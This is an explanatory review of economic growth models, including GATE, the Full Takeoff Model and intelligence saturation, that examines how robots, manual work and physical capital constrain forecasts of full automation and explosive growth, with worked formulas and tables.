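# Physical capital, robots and manual work as limits on full automation in AI growth models

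## What full automation means, and where machines and physical work enter a growth model

Economists use growth models to estimate how fast output would rise as machines take over work from people. Some of these models are also used to forecast the year by which machines will have taken over all of it. Many assume that computing power alone can carry out every task, but a lot of work is physical, and all production uses physical capital (machines, buildings, vehicles and infrastructure). The forecasts therefore depend partly on what people would still have to build before the whole economy could run without human labour, even if AI could do all desk work tomorrow.

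Full automation would require, at a minimum, building robots good enough for the manual jobs, enough of them to replace the people who do those jobs now, and the factories, mines and power stations that robots and data centres both need. Ajeya Cotra of the evaluation group METR calls the end point "self-sufficient AI", meaning AI joined to factories, mines, chip plants and robots so completely that it needs no mental or physical help from people. In Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, Cotra argues that this is nearly imminent, while the journalist Timothy B. Lee argues that it might never happen. They argue over tacit knowledge, the know-how that workers never write down, and over the shortcomings of today's humanoid robots.

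### Four events that forecasts run together

A cognitive task is work that someone can do through a computer alone. A physical task requires moving, handling or sensing things in the world. A phrase like "when AI automates the economy" can then mean any of four events:

- AI can do every cognitive task as well as a human professional. This is AGI (artificial general intelligence) in the narrow sense, and it does not require a robot body.
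- Machines can do every task in the economy, physical as well as cognitive, without human labour. This is full automation.
- Machines actually do every task, because firms have bought and installed enough of them.
- Output growth rises sharply.

Many published dates are for AGI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a panel's forecasts, made in spring 2026, for a commercial system that could beat the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. This definition excludes physical work such as roofing. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists, and the median year, if that happens, was 2050. FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates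 all cognitive labor?* (2026) tracks the dates of well-known forecasters. Despite the title, its working definition covers only "most purely cognitive labor", and the author acknowledges that some of the forecasters fit even that definition only loosely.

The best-known forecasts of full automation come from a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the wording of which is recorded by AI Impacts, a group that studies such forecasts. Some participants estimated when unaided machines could accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Others estimated when, for any occupation, "machines could be built" to do the same. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) reports a 50% chance of the first milestone by 2047. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, gives 2116 as the date for the second. The review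 describes this second milestone as requiring economic deployment, but the survey question asked only whether machines could be built. Because the two questions are logically close to equivalent, the 69-year gap suggests that respondents pictured different things, and neither date deserves much weight as a forecast of when robots will do manual work.

The definition of AGI can also change within a single paper. The abstract of *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) defines it as the ability to perform all tasks that humans can perform, while the introduction says all cognitive tasks. OpenAI's definition, which Cotra quotes in the newsletter Planned Obsolescence, covers "most economically valuable work", which, read literally, includes construction and farming.

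Firms may not use a machine even when it can do the job. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, point out that firms build robots only once wages have risen enough to make them profitable. Korinek and Suh add that people may choose to keep humans in some jobs, such as priest, judge and lawmaker.

Growth can speed up before full automation. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, define "explosive" growth as at least 30% a year, roughly ten times the usual rate. Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, leave out advances in robotics and, largely for that reason, end their analysis at 2030. In their extreme scenario, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by then and GDP grows by 15% a year, compared with 2% without AI. Conversely, if capable robots were rare and expensive, full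 automation might arrive years before growth rose much.

### Production functions and the capital stock

A production function is a formula that gives an economy's output from its inputs. The simplest version, Y = F(K, L), has two inputs, capital K and labour L. The modeller chooses where physical work enters the formula. In *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026), output depends on physical capital, which includes all machines that perform physical actions (robots and computing hardware included), and on cognitive input from people or AI. In this formula, AI can replace the person driving a digger but not the digger itself. Human manual work has no separate term, so the machines needed to replace it count as additional K.

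Each year's capital stock equals last year's, minus depreciation (what wears out), plus investment, the part of output that goes into new machines and buildings. Korinek and colleagues use a stock worth 3.5 years of output and a depreciation rate of 5% a year. An economy with output of 100 has capital of 350 and must invest 17.5 a year to replace what wears out. If it invests 24.5, the stock grows by 7, or 2%. For the stock to grow by 30%, the economy would have to invest 122.5, more than it produces. Steady growth of 30% a year therefore needs machines and buildings that yield much more output for their value than today's do, perhaps because robots run them day and night.

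The form of F determines how much output can grow when only one input grows. The Cobb-Douglas form multiplies the inputs together, each raised to a power equal to its share of income. With labour's share at 0.6, Y = K^0.4 × L^0.6. If both inputs start at 1, output is also 1. If labour then rises a thousandfold while capital stays fixed, output rises to about 63, and more labour would raise it further.

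The constant-elasticity (CES) form lets the modeller choose how readily one input replaces another. The elasticity of substitution is the percentage by which firms change the ratio of two inputs when their relative price changes by 1%. Cobb-Douglas is the special case where it equals 1. When it is below 1, the inputs are complements, so a shortage of one limits what more of the other can add. At an elasticity of 0.5, with the same starting shares, the formula becomes Y = 1 / (0.4/K + 0.6/L). The same thousandfold rise in labour now takes output to just under 2.5, and no amount of additional labour can raise it above 2.5.

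Trammell and Korinek put the present elasticity of substitution between capital and labour at no more than 1, and Erdil and Besiroglu cite a plausible range for the United States of 0.45 to 0.87. Across that range, the thousandfold rise in labour multiplies output by between 2 and 26, so the result depends heavily on which value a modeller picks.

Models of automation usually apply the CES form to tasks. Erdil and Besiroglu consider a case where machines supply some tasks almost without limit and people move into the fraction f that machines cannot do cheaply. Output then rises by a factor of f^((1−ρ)/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ and σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. With a somewhat pessimistic elasticity of one third, ρ is −2, and output rises about 32-fold if a tenth of tasks stay with people, 8-fold if a quarter do, and 2.8-fold if half do. Spread over ten years, those gains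 mean average growth of 41%, 23% and 11% a year, so the share of work that is physical matters a great deal. The formula also assumes that all workers whose tasks are automated, such as accountants and programmers, move into the remaining jobs. If none of them moved and half of all tasks still needed people, output would rise only 1.4-fold.

### Why growth can speed up once labour can be manufactured

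A modern economy can use its output to build more machines, but it can't use it to add workers at any useful speed. Each extra machine per worker adds less output than the one before, so long-run growth settles at the rate at which technology makes workers more productive, about 2% a year in rich countries. Anton Korinek's overview *The Economics of Transformative AI*, from the US National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), describes an age before industrialisation when land was the bottleneck and labour was the input that societies could reproduce. Erdil and Besiroglu argue that growth sped up over the long run because greater output supported more people, who found more ideas, which raised output again. AI that can stand in for workers could restart that loop.

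Trammell and Korinek consider the extreme case in which machines and workers are perfect substitutes, so output is Y = AK + BL, where K is the stock of machines and L is the number of workers. A is then "how many machines a machine can build per year". If machines wear out at rate d and the economy invests a share s of its output, the stock of machines soon grows at close to s × A − d. A shortage of workers doesn't slow this growth. It continues at that rate even if technology doesn't improve, and accelerates if A rises.

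Korinek and Suh simulate such an economy and get growth of 18% a year after full automation, against about 2% in their business-as-usual case. The result depends heavily on A, which they set at 0.5. With depreciation of 10%, their households save 56% of output, which gives the 18% growth (0.56 × 0.5 − 0.10 = 0.18). If A is instead 0.29, the output per unit of capital that Korinek and colleagues use for today's economy, the same equations give about 7%. A and the depreciation rate represent everything physical about the economy, from the time it takes to build a factory to the working life of a robot's motors.

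Trammell and Korinek note that this loop can start once machines can replace workers in making capital goods, even if they can't do every other job. Consumption may then grow more slowly wherever people are still needed. But digging ore, casting steel and building power stations are mostly physical work, which people would still have to do if AGI came without robots.

In Erdil and Besiroglu's model, investment adds to both ordinary capital and a stock of AI workers, and labour's exponent is 0.7. Growth passes 30% a year if an AI worker costs no more than s^(10/7) × 150,000 dollars, where s is the share of output invested. Using an estimate of the brain's computing rate and 2023 chip prices, they calculate a cost of 15,000 dollars per worker, so investing 20% of output would be enough.

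That price covers only computing hardware and electricity, so the easily met 20% requirement applies to AI workers that don't need robots. Erdil and Besiroglu say that robots may add to the cost, and mention about $100,000 for an industrial robot of the kind that does spot welding. If every AI worker needed one, their inequality would require the economy to invest 83% of its output, or 56% if half of them did. They also say that robots could become much cheaper as production grows. In addition, one robot might do more than one person's work.

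### Three physical limits, on a building site

If AI took over the design, ordering and scheduling for a block of flats, the crew building it could still finish late for three separate reasons.

The robots may lack the skill. Perhaps none can carry a window up a half-finished staircase, notice that the opening is out of square and pack the frame to fit. Korinek and Suh remark that moving a two-legged body over uneven ground takes a great deal of computation, although people find it effortless. Better software, better hands and more practice might help, but building more of the same robots does not. In a growth model, lack of skill appears as a share of tasks that machines cannot do at all, and it delays full automation itself.

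Another possibility is that the skill exists but there are too few robots. A machine may be able to fit windows, but the first few thousand go to whichever employers pay most, and this site keeps its human crew. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026), a report for the research group Epoch AI, starts from the fact that robots have to be manufactured, whereas anyone can copy software. A modeller can represent the shortage as a stock of robots that starts near zero and grows through investment. A natural measure of how fast it grows is the robot doubling time, which is the time it takes for the number of working robots to double.

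Robots can also stand idle because the site has no tower crane, steel, cement or grid connection. This is a shortage of capital, the K in the formulas. Where inputs are complements, a hundred robots with one crane can build only as fast as the crane allows. Existing capital seldom fills the gap. Korinek and Suh extend their model to capital that firms build for one task and cannot move to another, and find that a sudden burst of automation then has to wait while the right kind accumulates. New capital involves a construction lag, the time between committing resources to a factory or machine and its first output, and an adjustment cost, the extra expense of expanding quickly.

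Erdil and Besiroglu doubt that this last shortage would prevent explosive growth. They calculate that it would do so only if investment adjusted much more slowly than the economy grew. They note that China sustained growth of around 10% a year and briefly reached 15%, and they find it believable that AI could help double that rate. This is a fair argument that 30% growth is possible, but it is weak evidence of when it might happen, because China was catching up with technology that already existed elsewhere, and even its best year reached only half the threshold.

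Trammell and Korinek worry less about raw materials and land. Natural resources earn under 5% of income. In a Cobb-Douglas model where a fixed resource earns 5%, full automation lets output grow at 20 times the rate of technical progress, compared with 1.5 times when capital's share is a third. On this view, sunlight and ore are plentiful, but the equipment to collect and refine them could be scarce for years.

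The shortages can ease one another over time. William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), expect that AI with dextrous robots could eventually make its own parts, robots, factories and power plants. They expect a gradual start because people would have to help build the first sophisticated robots, but AI could shorten this stage by designing the robots and managing the human workers who assemble them.

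Evidence on how long this would take comes from five sources: the equations of two timeline models (GATE and the Full Takeoff Model), growth theory that treats physical work separately, data on what tasks work involves and how well robots do them, production records for robots and comparable goods, and input-output tables, which show what each industry needs from the others to expand.

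## How two timeline models treat physical work and capital

GATE and the Full Takeoff Model both forecast automation from the growth of computing power, and neither includes robots. In GATE, chips alone can replace manual workers such as bricklayers, while the Full Takeoff Model leaves manual labour out. The two also use different formulas to combine AI with physical capital, so the same shortage of machines and buildings slows growth in GATE but can almost stop it in the Full Takeoff Model.

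### How GATE automates a bricklayer

*GATE* (Erdil, Potlogea, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2025) describes the Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model, a simulation of the world economy that anyone can run on Epoch AI's website. In the model, spending on chips and research increases effective compute, which is computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that run on it. As effective compute grows, AI can do more tasks, which raises output, and part of the extra output pays for more chips. An imaginary planner who can see the whole future decides how to divide each year's output between consumption, computing hardware, hardware research, software research and all other capital.

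All the tasks in the economy lie on a line from 0 to 1, starting with the ones that are easiest for AI. The size of the largest training run determines how far along the line AI has got. The unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, a single step of computer arithmetic. With the default settings, AI can already do 10% of tasks at the start of 2025, when the largest training run stands at 5 × 10^25 FLOP. That share begins to rise at about 10^30.6 FLOP and reaches 100% at 10^36.5. Between those points,

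f = 0.1 + 0.9 × (log C − 30.6) / 5.9

where f is the share of tasks that AI can do, C is the effective compute that went into training, and the logarithm is to base 10. Each tenfold rise in C adds about 15 percentage points to f. AI can also make up for too small a training run by computing for longer on each job, which by default is worth up to a 300-fold increase in C.

This line does not separate physical tasks from cognitive ones. If bricklaying sits at 0.8, meaning that four fifths of all tasks are easier for AI, then AI can lay bricks once C reaches about 10^35.2.

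The next step is to replace actual bricklayers, and for this the model uses digital workers. A digital worker is the amount of computing that does one human worker's share of a task:

digital workers on a task = computing devoted to the task / computing that one worker's share requires

The requirement rises from 10^15 FLOP a year for the easiest task to 10^24 for the hardest. Erdil, Potlogea and colleagues based the low figure loosely on early character-recognition software, and the high one on an estimate of the human brain's computing rate, which they then raised. At 0.8 on the line, the formula gives 1.6 × 10^22 FLOP a year, about half of what one Nvidia H100 chip can do. That much computing hardware costs $16,000 at the model's starting prices. All the computing available for running AI at the start of 2025, which they put at 10^28 FLOP a year, could do the work of about 630,000 bricklayers.

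The model adds digital workers to human workers one for one, so half a million chips are enough to add a million bricklayers, even though chips alone can't lay bricks. These bricklayers also get cheaper over time. Under the default settings, computing hardware can eventually do 100,000 times more per dollar, and algorithms can become 10,000 times more efficient. At those limits, a digital bricklayer would need hardware worth about two thousandths of a cent. Better algorithms let the same chip do more, but they don't let one robot arm work on two building sites at once.

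A CES function then combines all the tasks into a single measure of work done, T:

T = (average of x^ρ over all tasks)^(1/ρ)

Here x is the number of workers on a task, human and digital together, and ρ is −0.65 by default, which gives an elasticity of substitution of about 0.6. Tasks are therefore complements. For example, a building firm with plenty of architects but few bricklayers doesn't build much. By default, people whose tasks AI takes over move to the remaining tasks immediately and at no cost, which makes those tasks less of a bottleneck.

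Users of GATE could try to represent physical work through this bottleneck by treating the hardest half of the line as manual. AI would then finish automating desk jobs first, and would need another 2,000-fold increase in training compute to finish automating manual ones. This would delay full automation only until the extra compute was available. The model would still leave out the time it takes to design, build and install robots.

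### Where physical capital holds GATE back

Even a digital bricklayer needs a cement mixer and scaffolding. In GATE these belong to the stock of physical capital, K, which covers everything except computing hardware. The last equation combines K with total work T in a Cobb-Douglas function:

Y = A × T^0.65 × K^0.35

Y is world output, and A is general technology, which the model holds constant. Users can add a term for land and natural resources, but it is off by default.

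As in any Cobb-Douglas function, a fixed stock of capital slows growth without ever stopping it. Here a thousandfold rise in T alone raises output 89-fold. Still, each extra digital worker adds less than the one before, so the planner has good reason to expand K as well, and doing that quickly costs extra:

spending = I + a × I² / (2K)

I is the new capital that the spending produces. The adjustment time, a, is roughly the time in which the economy could double its capital without serious extra cost, and its default is one year. Each year the capital stock gains I and loses 6.5% to depreciation.

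By default, the capital stock K is $450 trillion and output is $110 trillion a year. If the world invested all of this output in physical capital, the formula would give $99 trillion of new capital, with the other $11 trillion lost to adjustment costs. Depreciation would remove $29 trillion, so the stock would grow by $70 trillion, or about 15.5%. With an exponent of 0.35 on K, that alone would raise output by only about 5%.

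The result depends on the defaults, and users can change all of them. The last column below shows the result when one quantity at a time is set to each end of the range the model allows.

| Quantity | Default | Range | Growth of K with all output invested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital stock | $450 trillion | $200 trillion to $1 quadrillion | 38% to 4% |
| World output | $110 trillion a year | $105 trillion to $115 trillion | 15% to 16% |
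| Adjustment time | 1 year | 0.5 to 2 years | 17% to 14% |
| Depreciation | 6.5% a year | 0.3% to 20% | 22% to 2% |
| Elasticity of output to capital | 0.35 | 0.2 to 0.6 | 15.5% throughout |

The size of the capital stock matters most, and its default value is probably too high. Erdil, Potlogea and colleagues estimated it by dividing world savings, 27% of output, by a depreciation rate of 6%. This assumes that the stock stays constant, with savings only replacing what depreciates. But the stock has been growing along with the economy, so the usual method divides by depreciation plus growth. With growth of 3% a year, the estimate falls to $300 trillion, and the 15.5% becomes 25%.

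The adjustment time matters less. The default of one year is the low end of the one-to-three-year range that the paper cites from British data for 1970 to 2000. With three years, capital would grow by 12.5%. All such estimates come from periods of ordinary growth, so they are weak evidence about an attempt to double an economy's capital in a few years.

The paper's table of parameters is also misleading about this cost. According to the table, with an adjustment time of one year, an economy that invests 100% of its capital stock in a year loses around 70% of the spending, but the formula gives a loss of 27%. The shares lost and kept may be swapped in the table, since 73% of the spending does become capital. A 70% loss would require an adjustment time of about 16 years, far outside the model's allowed range.

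In GATE, K can eventually grow faster than 15.5% a year, because digital workers can raise output and therefore the amount available for investment. For K to grow by 30% a year while the world invests half its output, output would have to be about 3.5 times today's with the same capital. The Cobb-Douglas function allows this once T has risen about sevenfold, and that rise could come entirely from chips, including chips that the model counts as bricklayers and miners.

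GATE also has only one kind of output, which the planner can turn into anything. In the model, an extra trillion dollars of legal advice can become a trillion dollars of cranes and power stations, minus the adjustment cost. In a real economy, an AI boom that began in offices would produce a lot of advice and software long before it produced many cranes, which would still require physical work such as steelmaking.

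GATE also has no construction lag, so a firm that pays the adjustment cost gets its capital immediately. For computing hardware, the model does make rapid expansion very expensive. Erdil, Potlogea and colleagues looked at a study of 635 chip plants, which typically took 1.6 to 2.2 years from construction to production, and chose a steeper cost formula with an adjustment time of two years. Under that formula, adding as much computing hardware in a year as the world already has costs ten times the normal price, compared with 1.5 times for the same proportional addition to all other capital.

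If robots are anywhere in GATE, they are in this cheaper category, along with houses, roads and ports. Suppose the world bought 100 million robots in one year at $100,000 each, about the price that Erdil and Besiroglu mention for an industrial robot. The bill would be $10 trillion, or 2% of K. On top of normal replacement investment, the formula adds an adjustment cost of about 8%. So the model would let the world go from very few robots to 100 million in a year at little extra cost. If robots were a separate stock starting near zero, the same formula would give a much higher adjustment cost, because the cost rises with the size of the purchase relative to the existing stock.

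### What the builders of GATE concede

Erdil, Potlogea and colleagues acknowledge that tasks in GATE differ only in how hard they are for AI. They say the lack of a distinction between cognitive and manual tasks is "likely to be particularly consequential", partly because AI has so far progressed more slowly in the physical world. Physical digital workers also plausibly have a different production function, in which computing might be only one of several inputs.

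They also point out that GATE ignores training data. Text was cheap to collect, but data for tasks that need a body or physical experiments can be very expensive, and a shortage of it could make the model's automation dates too early. This problem is separate from the cost of robots, because even free robots would need data to learn tasks such as laying bricks.

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), the post that launched the model, is more direct about this assumption. In the model, AI without a body can replace human labour perfectly in every task, but the post acknowledges that in practice it would probably need equipment such as robots. Epoch AI links the assumption to an unrealistic result. With the default settings, the model's planner immediately puts 20% of world output, nearly $20 trillion a year, into AI development. That might be a sensible investment if a few thousand dollars of chips could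 replace a manual worker. If each replacement also needed a robot, the return would fall, and the planner would presumably spend less on chips and more on machines.

Erdil, Potlogea and colleagues leave robots out of the model. They argue that including manual tasks would take a lot of computation and would be "highly speculative", because there are no good measurements of the economic value of physical tasks or of robotics technology. Computation is a real constraint because the software searches for the best combination of five choices a year over about 160 years, and a stock of robots would add at least one more choice to each year.

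The lack of measurements is a weaker reason for leaving out the price of a robot, since GATE already contains several numbers that nobody can measure. For example, users can set the training compute for full automation anywhere from 10^33 to 10^41 FLOP, a 100-million-fold range. A guess at the price of a robot would have been no more speculative, and leaving it out implicitly assumes that the robot costs nothing.

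The paper calls growth in the number of digital workers "labour accumulation". Erdil, Potlogea and colleagues describe the term as a metaphor, since the economy actually accumulates computing hardware. The metaphor causes little trouble for desk work, because the same chips can do accounting and then draft contracts, and the planner in GATE moves computing between tasks just as freely. It fits physical work less well, because a digital worker doing physical work would need a body as well as a chip, and a machine that picks strawberries can't switch to fitting windows. General-purpose humanoid robots would reduce this problem if they worked well enough.

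Some omissions lower GATE's growth estimates. General technology never improves in the model, so AI can't speed up research in medicine, materials or manufacturing. Erdil, Potlogea and colleagues think this could make their growth estimates much too low. Better manufacturing technology would presumably also make robots cheaper. It is therefore hard to say whether GATE's growth rates are too high or too low overall. Its date for when AI can do every manual task is probably too early, because the model leaves out the need for robots and for data to train them.

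Epoch AI reports that, even under conservative assumptions, the simulated world in its GATE model accumulates enough effective compute to automate most tasks within two decades. Simulated growth during automation is 2 to 20 times the recent average of about 3% a year. In its guide to the model, Epoch AI warns that these results are conditional and are not its own forecasts. It recommends using GATE to study general patterns and describes the exact numbers as much less reliable. People who quote "two decades" as Epoch AI's forecast of full automation are therefore misreading the result, and they also overlook the role of robots.

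The paper's plans for later versions suggest that robots were not a high priority. Erdil, Potlogea and colleagues hope to eventually distinguish between types of tasks, such as manual and cognitive. But their four main directions for future work are market prices, training data, research outside AI, and limits on the supply of computing, such as electricity and chip plants. Training data is the closest of these to physical work, while electricity and chip plants matter because they limit computing.

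### The Full Takeoff Model

GATE took its link between compute and automation largely from an earlier model, the Full Takeoff Model. Tom Davidson built it while working for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, and explained it in the *Takeoff speeds report* (Davidson, 2023). He wanted to know how long it would take to go from AI that could do 20% of cognitive tasks to AI that could do all of them. He called this period "takeoff" and weighted each task by what people earned from doing it in 2020.

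Davidson defines AGI as AI that can do virtually all cognitive tasks, where "cognitive" includes anything the human brain does and anything someone could in principle do remotely. This covers more than work done through a computer. When a plumber fixes a leak, looking at it, planning the repair and deciding second by second how to move are all cognitive tasks, and only carrying out the movement is not. AGI in this sense would already have much of the skill that robots lack today, and the remaining problem would be building enough robot bodies for it to control.

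The *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* builds the model around three CES production functions, for goods and services, hardware research, and software research. Their inputs are physical capital, human labour and effective compute. Their outputs determine the extent of automation and how much capital and compute the economy has in the next period, while the modeller sets the path of the workforce's size in advance. Davidson assumes that physical capital does half the tasks in producing goods and services, 30% of the tasks in hardware research, where engineers need equipment to test new chips, and none in software research. Software can therefore improve very fast even before the rest of the economy has the machines it needs.

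For goods and services, he also gives a simplified version in Cobb-Douglas form:

Y = K^0.5 × L^(0.5 × (1 − f)) × C^(0.5 × f)

L is human labour, C is the effective compute used to run AI, and f is the share of cognitive tasks that AI has taken over. As f rises from 0 to 1, C gradually replaces L. The exponent on physical capital, K, stays at 0.5, so AI never takes over the work that machines and buildings do.

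The formula does not include manual workers. The 0.5 that L and C share is roughly labour's share of world income, which includes the wages of bricklayers, farmhands and cleaners, but Davidson treats all of it as payment for cognitive work. In an appendix headed "FTM assumes no tasks are done by physical labour", he writes that a better model would include physical labour and a second process by which robots take it over.

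Davidson acknowledges that half of world income is too high a figure for cognitive work alone. He thinks the error is modest, because cognitive labour is far more valuable than physical labour, even in manual jobs. He argues that plumbers are paid mainly for knowing what to change and how, and much less for moving their hands as instructed.

Davidson is probably right that a plumber's knowledge is currently worth more than an untrained person's labour, but it doesn't follow that an economy with unlimited knowledge and few robots could get most of a plumber's work done. Today's wages can't really settle the question, because customers pay for a plumber's knowledge and physical work together. If AI made the knowledge almost free, physical work would become the scarce part, and its price would rise.

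### Physical capital in the Full Takeoff Model

The full version of Davidson's model treats AI and physical capital as complements, which makes capital a much tighter constraint than in GATE. Davidson reports that if capital and technology stay fixed while the supply of cognitive labour grows without limit, output rises only about fourfold. A CES formula gives a fourfold limit when capital has a share of one half and the elasticity of substitution is two thirds (0.5^−2 = 4). In GATE, output has no upper limit under the same conditions, and a millionfold increase in work would raise it nearly 8,000-fold.

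Davidson gives the example of building a house, which needs physical inputs that no amount of thinking can replace. Going from 100 billion to a trillion AGIs might therefore increase output by much less than a factor of two. This seems more accurate than GATE's formula, at least over a few years. A trillion expert builders with today's cranes and cement works would find better ways to use them, but they wouldn't build thousands of times more houses.

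Capital growth in the model goes through three phases. At first AI raises output a lot, the economy reinvests some of the gain, and the capital stock grows faster. Then cognitive work becomes so plentiful that more of it adds little output. Capital now limits output, so investment stops accelerating. Eventually capital growth speeds up again as general technology improves, but the stock takes many decades to start doubling every year.

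Davidson considers this last delay unrealistic. It arises because the model assumes general technology improves at a fixed rate, whatever AI does. He expects that billions of AGIs would need much less time to design robot factories that could collectively copy themselves within a year, so he thinks the model overstates how long the economy would be short of capital. But his alternative relies on robots, which the model doesn't include, and the report's equations give no estimate of how long the first robot factories would take to build.

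Physical production affects the forecast dates through the supply of chips. Davidson's simulation includes a point he calls "wake up", when investors grasp what AI is worth. AI companies then rapidly take a larger share of the world's existing chips for training. After this initial surge, spending on computing hardware grows by about 22% a year, plus whatever AI adds to the growth of world output. Davidson treats this spending as a measure of how many chips the world makes, so the 22% represents building and expanding chip plants. He also includes an optional delay between designing a new chip and manufacturing it.

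He considers the assumption about AI's contribution conservative, because if demand for chips were very high, people would direct AI towards making them. That is reasonable for designing a plant and managing its construction. But the plant also needs clean rooms, concrete and very precise machines, and the model does not separately represent the people who build and install these.

### What the 2045 date refers to

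Davidson and Epoch AI ran the model many times with inputs drawn at random from ranges of plausible values. According to the *Description of the Full Takeoff Model*, the median date for AGI was 2045 and the median takeoff lasted 3.6 years, provided that AGI arrived before 2100. The starting point for these 2023 forecasts is out of date. The largest training run Davidson knew of had used about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, whereas GATE, published two years later, starts with a run 17 times as large.

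The 2045 date refers to when AI could do all cognitive work, given up to a year of engineering and changes to how people work. It is not a forecast of full automation. Davidson trusts his forecasts of what AI can do more than his forecasts of its economic effects, partly because those effects depend on how far a lack of physical equipment or labour would hold AI back.

In a shorter article, *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, Davidson (2023) allowed for some delay. He guessed that AI would need about three years to go from being able to do 20% of cognitive tasks to being able to do all of them. If AI shared human goals, however, he expected it to take about ten years to go from actually doing 20% of economic tasks to doing more than 95%. His reasons were that new technologies normally spread slowly, workers and organisations would resist, and people would be cautious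 about handing over decisions. He did not mention the time needed to build robots, so ten years could be too short for a country with many AGIs and few robots, although AI might also help to build the robots faster.

Physical shortages could delay AGI by weakening the boost that AI gives to research and output as it takes over tasks. Davidson's model gives a rough upper limit on this part of the delay, because he ran several scenarios with and without the boost. In his central scenario, takeoff lasted 5 years with the boost and 14 years without it. Physical shortages could remove only some of the boost, because AI could still improve software without doing physical work.

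GATE and the Full Takeoff Model use similar amounts of compute as thresholds for very different events, full automation in GATE and AGI in the Full Takeoff Model. Both draw on Ajeya Cotra's 2020 estimates, which compare AI with brains and evolution. In the Full Takeoff Model, Davidson puts the compute needed for AGI at 10^36 FLOP, using the algorithms of 2020. In GATE, Erdil, Potlogea and colleagues assume that AI can do every task in the economy at 10^36.5 FLOP, using the algorithms of 2025. Cotra's estimates cover the training of an AI system and include nothing for a body.

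## Growth theory that separates cognitive from physical work

GATE assumes that computer chips can do manual work such as bricklaying, and the Full Takeoff Model leaves manual workers out, so neither model shows how much the economy could grow if AI did unlimited desk work while people still did all the manual work. GATE's equation for combining tasks gives a rough answer, and several growth theorists have built models of the same problem.

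### How far output could rise without robots

GATE's measure of total work, as described earlier, is

T = (average of x^ρ over all tasks)^(1/ρ), with ρ = −0.65

where x is the number of human and digital workers on each task. If every task starts with one unit of labour, T is 1. Now suppose that 40% of tasks are physical and only people can do them, while AI supplies unlimited work on the other 60%. The 40% is only an illustration, since measured shares vary a lot with the definition of physical work.

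Because ρ is negative, a huge x raised to the power ρ is close to zero. The cognitive tasks drop out of the average and leave

T = (0.4 × x^−0.65)^(−1/0.65) = 4.1 × x

where x is now the number of people on each manual task. If everyone who did desk work moves to manual work, x rises from 1 to 2.5 and T rises about 10-fold. If nobody moves, T rises only 4.1-fold.

The table shows how many times larger output becomes, both with today's machines and buildings and after capital has grown in step with output. It uses GATE's exponents, 0.65 on T and 0.35 on physical capital.

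| | Work done (T) | Output, capital fixed | Output once capital catches up |
|---|---|---|---|
| All workers move to manual tasks | 10.2 | 4.5 | 10.2 |
| Nobody moves | 4.1 | 2.5 | 4.1 |

These are upper limits that more AI cannot raise. Most of the gain comes early. If all workers move and each cognitive task gets 100 times its original labour, T is already 8.4.

A tenfold rise is still enormous. An economy growing at 30% a year would take almost nine years to achieve it, so explosive growth could begin without capable robots and then end. But the top row optimistically assumes that every accountant becomes a competent roofer or nurse, and the last column requires ten times as many machines and buildings, which the same manual workers would have to build.

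With full movement of workers and enough capital, the ceiling is 59-fold if 20% of tasks stay manual, and 3.7-fold if 60% do.

### Intelligence saturation

Kording and Marinescu (2025), in *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work*, build a full model of this ceiling. They start from the idea in robotics that a physical tool, such as an arm or an excavator's shovel, changes the world, and intelligence makes the change less wasteful. Once the excavator is digging as well as its hydraulics allow, a more intelligent controller adds nothing, which they call intelligence saturation.

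Their intelligence sector covers work that people can do virtually, which matches cognitive tasks as defined here. Their physical sector covers all work that requires physical presence. It includes surgery, classroom teaching and arguing a case in court, so it is much broader than manual labour.

Each sector combines its own kind of capital with workers, who can move freely between the two:

P = (0.7 × K^−0.67 + 0.3 × Lp^−0.67)^(−1/0.67)

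I = (a^0.45 × C^0.55 + (1 − a)^0.45 × Li^0.55)^(0.94/0.55)

Y = (0.2 × P^−0.67 + 0.8 × I^−0.67)^(−1/0.67)

P is physical output, made with physical capital K and workers Lp. I is intelligence output, made with AI capital C (effective compute) and workers Li. Y is total output, and a is the share of intelligence tasks that AI has taken over. The numbers are baseline values, only some of which come from data.

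| Quantity | Baseline | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Elasticity between physical and intelligence output | 0.6 | Estimates for capital and labour in US manufacturing |
| Elasticity between physical capital and workers | 0.6 | The same estimates |
| Elasticity between intelligence tasks | 2.2 | Estimates for similar traded goods |
| Returns to scale in the intelligence sector | 0.94 | Estimates for professional services |
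| Weight of physical output in Y | 0.2 | Chosen for illustration |
| Weight of capital in physical output | 0.7 | Chosen for illustration |
| Physical capital, for a total workforce of 1 | 1.38 | 4.6 units per worker, with 30% of workers in physical jobs |
| AI capital | 9 | Chosen so that AI is abundant |

Kording and Marinescu suggest, as a rough guess, that computers had automated about 14% of intelligence tasks by 2018. From that starting point, their baseline values imply that output nearly doubles if AI takes over every intelligence task while the stock of AI stays the same. Adding unlimited AI then multiplies output by another 3.2, for a ceiling of about six times the starting level. This is the same order of magnitude as the ceilings from GATE's equation.

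In this model, doubling physical capital raises the ceiling by half. Even unlimited physical capital raises it only to about 29 times the starting level, because people still have to operate the machines.

In the model, AI has two opposing effects on wages. It makes each physical worker more productive, for instance by planning a restaurant's purchases better. But it also pushes people out of desk jobs and into physical jobs, where the number of kitchens, vans and diggers hasn't changed. In the baseline, with AI capital fixed, wages peak when AI does around a third of intelligence tasks. When it does all of them, wages are about a fifth below the peak.

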